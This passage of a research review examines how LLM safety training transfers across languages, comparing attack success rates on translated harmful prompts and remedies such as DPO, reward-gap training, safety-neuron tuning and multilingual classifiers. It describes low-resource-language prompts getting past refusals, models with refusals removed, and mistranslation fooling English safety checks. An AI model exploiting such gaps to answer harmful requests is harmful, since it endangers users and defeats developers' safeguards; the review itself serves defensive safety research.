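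The two starting models also differed in more than size. Krasnodębska and colleagues used models that a third party had already altered, and the models' names suggest that it used a different method for each. Before any retraining, the altered 8B model answered about 16% of lower-resource prompts in the wrong language. Meta's released 8B model and the altered 70B model almost never did this. So the 8B model's tendency to answer in the wrong language began with the alteration, and training on the English labels made it worse.

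The altered 70B model had also written the harmful answers that the training data marks as worse, so DPO taught it to avoid its own typical answers, while the 8B model learned to avoid another model's. This should have helped the 70B model most in the languages that the training data included. It may partly explain why twelve-language training worked so well at 70B, and a stronger twelve-language result makes the share of the gain recovered by English-only training look smaller.

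The twelve-language runs also differed from the English-only runs in the number of training examples, with 34,668 pairs against 2,889. Judging from the settings, the 70B model seems to have taken about half as many update steps on the same English data (roughly 180 against 360), because more processors shared each step. It had clearly learned to refuse in English by then, but more steps might have changed its behavior in Slovenian.

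Perhaps the most serious problem is that Meta had already trained both models to refuse, reportedly in several languages. The alteration suppressed that behavior but may have left much of the underlying mechanism in place, so training on English labels could have restored refusal in every language at once. This would explain why English-only training worked so much better here than in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where Llama 2 had no earlier safety training. If so, the RefusEU results show how well English labels restore refusal, which may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

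The "low-resource" group also has more text available than its name suggests. Polish is only one class below English in the usual six-class ranking, and all six languages in the group are official languages of the European Union. A result for Slovenian and Latvian may therefore not hold for languages with less text, such as Yoruba or Tajik.

### Training on one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also retrained the altered 8B model on each of the other eleven languages alone, and tested each version in all twelve. For each training language, the table below gives the average result across the other eleven test languages. The last column gives the share of answers in the language of the prompt, for the lower-resource test languages only.

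| Training language | ASR, same language | ASR, other high-resource | ASR, other lower-resource | Right language, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 49% |
| French | 1.1% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 16% |
| German | 1.2% | 4.4% | 7.7% | 13% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 5.5% | 11.8% | 44% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 83% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 6.5% | 16.9% | 77% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 7.9% | 10.2% | 30% |
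| Polish | 3.4% | 7.0% | 10.4% | 31% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 33% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% | 41% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 7% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 28% |

Labels in any language brought the ASR far below its starting level of about 59%, but English labels transferred best. After training on English, the ASR was 6.2% in Latvian, while after training on Latvian, it was 35% in English. This could be because Llama knows English much better, or because the suppressed refusal mechanism was most closely tied to English.

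The paper reports that transfer is more effective between related languages, but only some pairs support this. Training on Polish left an ASR of 5.6% in Czech, and training on Spanish left 1.9% in Portuguese. However, training on Portuguese left 13.9% in Italian, almost three times as much as in German.

The last column supports the suspicion about wrong-language answers. Among the six high-resource training languages, Italian and Portuguese led to the most right-language answers and the highest ASR in lower-resource languages. French showed the opposite pattern. English fits less well, because it combined a low ASR with right-language answers about half the time. The Lithuanian row shows that answering in the wrong language didn't guarantee safety.

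The quality of the labels may explain some of the differences. A researcher checked 100 training pairs per language, using machine translations into English. All the preferred answers were proper refusals, but the rejected answers were dangerous in 93 of the English pairs and only 57 of the German ones.

The matrix covers only the 8B model, so it can't show whether a larger one transfers more evenly. It does show that the results are sensitive to the training language, since changing it from French to Italian raised the average ASR in lower-resource languages by 11 points, nearly twice the difference between the two model sizes after English-only training. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the size difference would remain if training were repeated on the same data.

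### Qwen and Gemma in five languages

Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) tested around 40 models in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, including seven sizes of Qwen2.5, which makes it possible to look for a trend that two sizes can't reveal. Their test, M-ALERT, has about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They produced the non-English prompts with Google Translate and two open translation models, then used an automatic quality measure to pick the best version of each. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers.

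Size had no clear relation to safety among the models tuned to follow instructions. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, did better than several models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. The three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) gave safe answers 98.7%, 99.0% and 99.1% of the time, so there was little room for size to make a difference.

Averages over all five languages can hide a change in the gap between English and the other four. The next table shows English separately from the others for six sizes of the tuned Qwen2.5 models, with averages recalculated from the published scores. The last column gives the cross-lingual safety gap in percentage points.

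| Parameters | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in the other four | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.37% | 14.00% | +7.63 |
| 1.5B | 2.81% | 4.53% | +1.72 |
| 3B | 3.37% | 1.84% | −1.53 |
| 14B | 2.18% | 1.10% | −1.08 |
| 32B | 3.23% | 1.26% | −1.97 |
| 72B | 3.28% | 1.27% | −2.01 |

The safety gap between English and the other four languages shrinks quickly between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and changes little after that. Size therefore seems to matter among very small models, which may be too weak in German or Italian to apply what they learned in English. Beyond 3 billion parameters, these models were safer in the other four languages than in English. Requests for propaganda, such as fake news articles, contribute heavily to the English failures. About a third of the 72B model's answers to these requests counted as unsafe in English, compared with 0.2% in Italian.

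Size had a clearer effect on base models, before instruction tuning. Qwen2.5's base models gave safe answers 61% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters and 88% at 32 billion, but only 79% at 72 billion. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that good safety tuning may matter more than size, which would explain why the trend fades after tuning. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters.

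M-ALERT can't show whether the tuned Qwen models generalized from English labels, because their safety data may have included all five languages it tests. Those languages are also all high-resource, while the strongest evidence against larger models comes from languages with less data.

### Size comparisons in lower-resource languages

On RefusEU's test set, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a lower ASR than the 7-billion-parameter version, both in English (3.1% against 6.7%) and in the six lower-resource languages (3.7% against 16.6%, averaging the paper's rates for each language). The larger model's cross-lingual safety gap was therefore under 1 point, compared with about 10 for the smaller model.

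In Yoruba, the smaller of the same two Qwen2.5 models complied with 74.0% of harmful prompts and the larger with 61.5%, a modest improvement. The figures come from separate studies, so differences in method could explain some or all of it.

The Qwen2.5 results suggest that the size a model needs depends on the language. The gap had closed by 3 billion parameters in four major European languages and nearly closed by 14 billion in six smaller ones, but it was still very wide at 14 billion in Yoruba. This is consistent with refusal carrying over once a model knows a language well enough. However, the three tests used different prompts and judges, and Qwen's developers may have included more safety data in the better-resourced languages.

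The Apertus results, by contrast, suggest that larger models carry English safety labels over less well. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports an attack success rate of 10.1% on translated prompts for the 8B model and 13.0% for the 70B model, although the 70B model was slightly safer in English. Averaging the paper's rates for RefusEU's six lower-resource languages gives 9.9% for the 8B model and 14.3% for the 70B model, making Apertus a second family in which the smaller model was safer in those languages. In the five sub-Saharan African languages, the two sizes were almost equal, at 10.0% and 10.4%.

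With localized prompts, the order on the main test set reversed again, and the 70B model was safer, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.0% against 12.2% for the 8B model. But on the second test set, the 70B model was slightly worse even with localized prompts (9.3% against 8.7%). Both sizes of Apertus are also far less safe in translation than a newer 8B version, whose ASR was 1.9%. The newer version refuses many more harmless prompts, but the contrast supports the paper's suggestion that a model's safety across languages depends more on how its developer aligned it than on its size.

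A small model can also look safe because it can't answer. In the Nigerian tests described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower ASR in Yoruba than Llama 3.3 70B but understood far fewer of the prompts. In Nigerian Pidgin, which both understood better, the larger model had the lower ASR.

This table puts the comparisons side by side. Each cell gives the failure rate in English, then in the other language or languages.

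| Models | Other languages | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Six in RefusEU | 0.6% / 18.5% | 3.3% / 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | Six in RefusEU | 6.7% / 16.6% | 3.1% / 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B (compliance) | Yoruba | 9.6% / 74.0% | 4.9% / 61.5% |
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | 59, translated prompts | 6.8% / 10.1% | 5.3% / 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Yoruba | 34% / 11% | 16% / 31% |

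Llama's two rows show opposite effects of model size, even though the models are closely related. The larger model has a much smaller gap in the European languages but a higher ASR in Yoruba. Limited language ability could explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B probably knows enough Slovenian to give a harmful answer but not enough Yoruba.

Scoring answers for quality avoids rewarding a model that doesn't understand the question. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) translated 500 questions that a child might ask into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support, so a garbled answer or a bare refusal would score badly. The smaller Llama models and Qwen3 8B had the largest drops in score in Urdu and Hindi, while several stronger models matched or exceeded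 their English scores.

These results suggest that larger models are better at giving safe and useful answers in other languages. But they aren't direct evidence about refusal, and a model could score well because it understands Urdu, even if it learned nothing from English safety labels.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would train several sizes of one model family in the same way and vary only the language of the safety labels. Apertus and Olmo would be good choices because their developers publish the training data, so researchers could check which languages and safety examples it already contains. The experiment should start from base models that have never had safety training, rather than models whose refusals have been removed. Researchers should also test each size before safety training, because base models can differ greatly in how often they give harmful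 answers.

For each model size, the researchers would train one copy on English labels and another on the same number of labels in the target language. A third copy would get only harmless examples, to separate the effect of safety labels from the effect of general tuning. The labelled sets should also contain harmless prompts, to discourage over-refusal. Every English-label copy would be trained until it reaches the same attack success rate in English, so that differences in how well the models learned the labels aren't mistaken for differences in transfer. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

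The test languages should range from French through Slovenian to Yoruba, with native speakers checking the prompts and a sample of the answers. The judges would record each answer's language and whether it was harmful, a refusal or irrelevant. Harmless questions about the same topics could separately test how well the model understands each language.

The main result would be the share of the improvement from target-language labels that a model achieves with English labels alone. If this share rises with model size even among prompts that all the models understand, larger models carry English labels over better. If it rises only when poorly understood prompts are included, the benefit comes from larger models' competence in more languages. If the share stays flat while the number of competent harmful answers grows, size makes the safety problem worse.

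## How much non-English safety data is needed to close the gap?

Between 100 and 1,000 translated examples per language are often enough to greatly lower a model's measured failure rate. English examples alone sometimes produce most of that improvement and sometimes none. Larger datasets lower failure rates further, but they are hard to add without making the model refuse harmless requests or lose some of its other abilities. The remedies differ mainly in what a developer has to supply for each language.

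| Remedy | Needed in each language | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference data | Prompts and judgements from speakers | The model |
| Translated or generated safety data | Prompts with good answers, or with good and bad ones | The model |
| Reward-gap training | About 100 translated pairs of answers | The model |
| Neuron or pathway training | Several hundred translated prompts and refusals | Under 1% of the model's parameters |
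| Consistency training and self-distillation | Translated prompts without answers | The model |
| Translation into English before a check | A good translation system | Nothing in the model |
| Multilingual safety classifier | Labelled examples for the classifier | A separate model |

### Human judgements and translated ones

The most demanding approach is to ask speakers of each language to write harmful prompts and judge the answers. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, which produced the Aya red-teaming set. Few have repeated it on a larger scale because, according to *How I Aligned Your Model*, recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and human testing rarely reaches low-resource languages.

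Some training methods require less work from each annotator. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a project for Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, that cut toxicity by 99%. The project combined supervised fine-tuning with a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs of answers.

Translating English labels is far cheaper, but the quality of the translations matters more than the number. In a Hindi project covered by the same review, 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Another project trained open multilingual models to copy refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered refusals raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of them were ambiguous. Fine-tuning on a new language sometimes weakens a model's existing safety behavior, even when the data is harmless.

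### Training on MSafeTemp

The training half of MSafeTemp starts from 2,000 English prompts and expands them into 44 languages with the template method described earlier. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general examples. (Llama and Olmo got a sample of 400,000 rows from this mix.)

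They then ran DPO on the tuned model's own answers. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus-8B concerned harmful prompts, because the tuned model almost never produced a harmful answer to use as the rejected one. So this stage mostly taught the model not to refuse harmless requests.

The table shows results on the HarmBench part of MSafeTemp, averaged over all 60 languages, and on two tests of general ability. All figures are percentages.

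| Model and stage | ASR | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, as released | 10.3 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| after fine-tuning | 3.0 | 13.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| after DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| after fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| after DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, as released | 21.5 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
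| after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 28.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| after DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by more than 85% in all three models. After fine-tuning, over-refusal was lower in Apertus and slightly higher in Llama, but Olmo refused harmless prompts seven times as often as before. A second judge that counted only full refusals found much less over-refusal in the fine-tuned models than the first judge did, so many of the answers the first judge counted as refusals were probably hedged or partial.

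The 7 to 16 point loss in maths may have little to do with safety. When the researchers gave the same training to the base version of Apertus, its maths score fell only from 49.9% to 46.9%. The released version ended close to that level, which suggests that training on the new general examples partly overwrote what the model had learned from the original developer's better ones.

These results are for the whole mix. They don't show how much the non-English part contributes, because *How I Aligned Your Model* reports no comparison run with the same amount of English-only safety data.

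### Matching the English reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, needed far less data. They took 100 English pairs of safe and unsafe answers and machine-translated them into six languages. Their method relies on a model's reward gap, which measures how strongly it favors the safe answer:

$$g = \frac{\log p(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log p(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

Here $y_w$ is the safe answer, $y_l$ is the unsafe one, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic, and 0.04 in Bengali. Languages with smaller gaps tended to have higher failure rates.

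Training then pulls each language's gap towards the English one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\, g_{\text{target}} - g_{\text{English}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2\big]$$

- $g_{\text{target}}$: the gap in the other language, in the model under training
- $g_{\text{English}}$: the gap for the same pair in English, in a frozen copy of the original model
- $\beta$: a scaling constant
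- $h$ and $h_0$: the activations for the English prompt in the model under training and in the frozen copy

With $\beta = 1$, the first term for an average Bengali pair starts at $(0.04 - 1.58)^2 \approx 2.4$ and reaches zero once the Bengali gap equals the English one. DPO has no such target, so its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The second term keeps the model's English behavior unchanged.

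Zhao and colleagues compared the method with DPO on the same 700 pairs (100 in English and 100 in each of the six other languages). These are their MultiJail failure rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | Untuned | DPO | Reward-gap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
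| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

DPO on 100 translated pairs more than halved the failure rate in Bengali but barely changed it in Swahili. Gemma 2 9B improved less. Its average failure rate fell from 11.0% to 10.6% with DPO and to 6.8% with reward-gap training. The gains from adding more pairs shrank quickly, and some of the other methods did worse when given too many pairs.

The English target was essential, since replacing it with Llama's own Bengali gap raised the average failure rate from 31.9% to 58.2%. General ability in other languages was largely preserved, with general knowledge scores falling by less than one point and maths scores rising by 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues don't report over-refusal alongside these results.

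A later test casts doubt on the size of the improvement. The MSafeTemp researchers ran MultiJail on the published reward-gap version of Llama and measured an ASR of 3.9% on non-English prompts, compared with 3.3% for the untuned model. The most likely explanation is that Zhao and colleagues counted any response other than a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, even an irrelevant answer. Much of their improvement may therefore come from irrelevant answers turning into refusals. Getting a clear refusal is useful to a Swahili speaker, but the change prevents less harm than the table suggests.

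### Training only the safety neurons

Work from 2026 tries to improve safety by changing a very small part of the network. Zhang and colleagues first measured how much a model's output changes when they switch off each neuron in its attention layers, the parts that move information between tokens. They did this with 802 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones, and found each language's safety neurons by subtraction:

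$$S_{\text{language}} = \text{Top}_{3\%}(\text{harmful}) \setminus \text{Top}_{3\%}(\text{harmless})$$

In a layer with 10,000 neurons, for example, 300 would rank in the top 3% on harmful prompts. More than 90% of those also rank in the top 3% on harmless prompts, because they are involved in general language processing. Excluding these leaves fewer than 30 safety neurons. A shared safety neuron appears in both the English set and the set for another language.

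Zhang and colleagues translated the 802 prompts and their refusals, then trained only the English safety neurons on the translations. This is meant to make harmful prompts in Bengali activate the neurons that already produce refusals in English.

*Who Bridges Safety?* extends this from single neurons to pathways, which are links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. The researchers kept a link if the two neurons were active together more consistently on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or if setting the first neuron to its average activity on harmless prompts changed the second by more than chance would explain. They then trained only the parameters attached to the English pathways, at most 0.71% of the total.

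The paper compares average failure rates on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 12.3% | 34.9% |
| DPO | 11.5% | 17.1% |
| Reward-gap training | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Shared safety neurons | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Safety pathways | 2.3% | 4.6% |

The comparison with DPO is unfair. The DPO and reward-gap figures match those that Zhao and colleagues published, so those models were trained on only 100 pairs per language, while the neuron method used 802 prompts. A better test is to train all of a model's parameters on the same translated refusals. Each cell below gives the MultiJail failure rate after full training, then after training only the selected part.

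| Study | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 8.8% / 1.6% | 9.3% / 8.8% | 3.8% / 2.2% |
| Pathways | 8.7% / 2.5% | 24.5% / 8.3% | 8.9% / 5.0% |

Selective training did better every time, but the margin varied widely. Its clearest benefit may be preserving general ability. In the neuron study, full training broke Gemma, cutting its general-knowledge score from 79% to 13%, while neuron training left the score unchanged. In the pathway study, ordinary adapters matched pathway training on Gemma and came within a point of it on Llama. Choosing the right parameters clearly mattered only on Qwen.

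Over-refusal on XSTest stayed low after pathway training, falling in Gemma and Llama and rising from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. But XSTest is in English, so it doesn't measure over-refusal in the languages the method is supposed to improve.

### Translated prompts, or English data alone

Two methods need no answers in the other languages. One, from *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds a consistency loss to ordinary safety training in one language. The model processes the same prompt in several languages, and the added loss falls as the activations for each version come closer to pointing along the same line. If training teaches the model to refuse the English version, the Bengali version should then trigger the same refusal. Bu and colleagues report better safety in several models, with limited effect on general ability.

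*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy sees a harmful prompt in, say, Javanese together with the English version, and has instructions to reason in English before answering in Javanese. The student copy sees only the Javanese prompt. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\, D\big(p_{\text{student},t}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher},t}\big)\Big]$$

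$D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at token $t$, and $L$ is the length of the answer. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which tends to happen at the words that begin a refusal. The paper reports better safety than fine-tuning or DPO. However, the method can't teach the student to refuse a request that the teacher doesn't refuse in English.

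The neuron and pathway studies both included runs that used only English safety data. These runs come closest to showing how much safety data in the other languages adds. The table gives average MultiJail failure rates.

| Study and model | Untuned | English data only | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
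| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

English data alone produced 70% of the full improvement in Llama and 84% in Gemma's pathway run, but it made Gemma worse in the neuron study. It didn't help Qwen in either study, although the pathway paper elsewhere reports a rate of 28.1% for the untuned Qwen. If that is correct, English data helped slightly. Adding several hundred translated examples per language lowered the failure rate in every row, so the translations seem worth the small effort in case the English training doesn't transfer.

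Other researchers edit the model directly. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates a change to a few weights that moves the activations for harmful prompts in low-resource languages towards those that lead to refusal in a high-resource language. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this lowered ASR across eight languages with negligible effect on reasoning. But the self-distillation paper argues that training-free methods often work on one test and not on another. In its comparison, a method based on the refusal direction left Qwen3-8B with a failure rate of 23.5%, slightly higher than the untuned model's 21.7%.

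### Checking requests outside the model

A developer can also screen requests without changing the model. The simplest way is to translate each request into English and run an English safety classifier on the translation. For most low-resource languages, this works better than running a classifier on the original text, according to a study of toxic text that Lemofouet and colleagues review. In the RefusEU experiments, Krasnodębska and colleagues found that translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models and lower-resource languages, but brought little benefit to the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

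The weakness of this approach is that the classifier judges the translation while the model answers the original. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* warns that translation into English may change or remove harmful intent. For example, mistranslation turned the MultiJail question about illegal drugs into one about medicine, which an English classifier would not flag as harmful. The risk is greatest where the model understands a language better than the translation system does. Translation errors can also make an innocent question sound dangerous, which leads to over-refusal.

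Multilingual classifiers avoid the translation step. Kumar, Jain and colleagues built PolyGuard (2025), which covers 17 languages, and a test set that combines real multilingual conversations with translations checked by people. CultureGuard, trained on 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages, outperformed classifiers trained on translated English data. SEALGuard, for Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over Meta's Llama Guard.

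These classifiers have the same coverage problem as the models they protect. In languages outside PolyGuard's 17, the classifier relies on its own cross-lingual transfer, which may fail for the same reasons as a model's refusals. The amount of data is not always the obstacle. ConsistentGuard outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples to explain its reasoning consistently across languages. A classifier also protects only the products that run it, so it doesn't help people who download an open model and use it alone.

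### Languages and local harms missing from the data

MSafeTemp provides the broadest test of unseen languages, because 16 of its 60 languages appear only in the evaluation. The table gives the ASR on translated prompts before and after fine-tuning and DPO.

| Model | 43 trained languages (without English) | 16 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
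| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The improvement carried over almost completely to the unseen languages, but many of them have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, for instance, and Galician to Portuguese. The weakest results for Apertus were in Zulu, where the ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. Training on a language didn't guarantee improvement either. Olmo's ASR in Amharic, one of the trained languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, perhaps because the training taught the model to answer prompts it had previously failed to follow.

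Llama's over-refusal rate, averaged from the paper's figures, rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the unseen languages but stayed almost level in the trained ones (4.6% before and 4.8% after). In Irish, Welsh and Urdu it ended above 13%. The model seems to have learned to refuse in the unseen languages more readily than it learned when not to refuse.

Smaller experiments also show that safety training in some languages can help in others, but not in all of them. Zhang and colleagues left one language at a time out of their neuron training. When they left out Bengali, Llama's failure rate in that language still fell from 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the test set. In the self-distillation paper's comparison, DPO on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali left Qwen3-8B's failure rate in Swahili unchanged at 94.9%. A rate that high may include many incoherent answers, but the training evidently did not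 turn them into refusals.

The effect on local harms is harder to judge. On localized prompts in the unseen languages, MSafeTemp training lowered the ASR from 13.7% to 0.1% in Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% in Llama. But these prompts insert a local group or event into a type of request that also exists in English, and the training data contained about 39,000 localized prompts in other languages. A model could therefore refuse them by recognising the type of request, without any information about the local group or event.

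English templates also miss purely local harms such as *jeonse* fraud. Oppong and colleagues therefore call for training data that covers more languages and includes harm as people in each culture express it. The best evidence that such data helps comes from LionGuard 2, a classifier trained on Singapore's own categories of harm and on text that mixes languages as Singaporeans do. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and adding directly translated training data made it worse.
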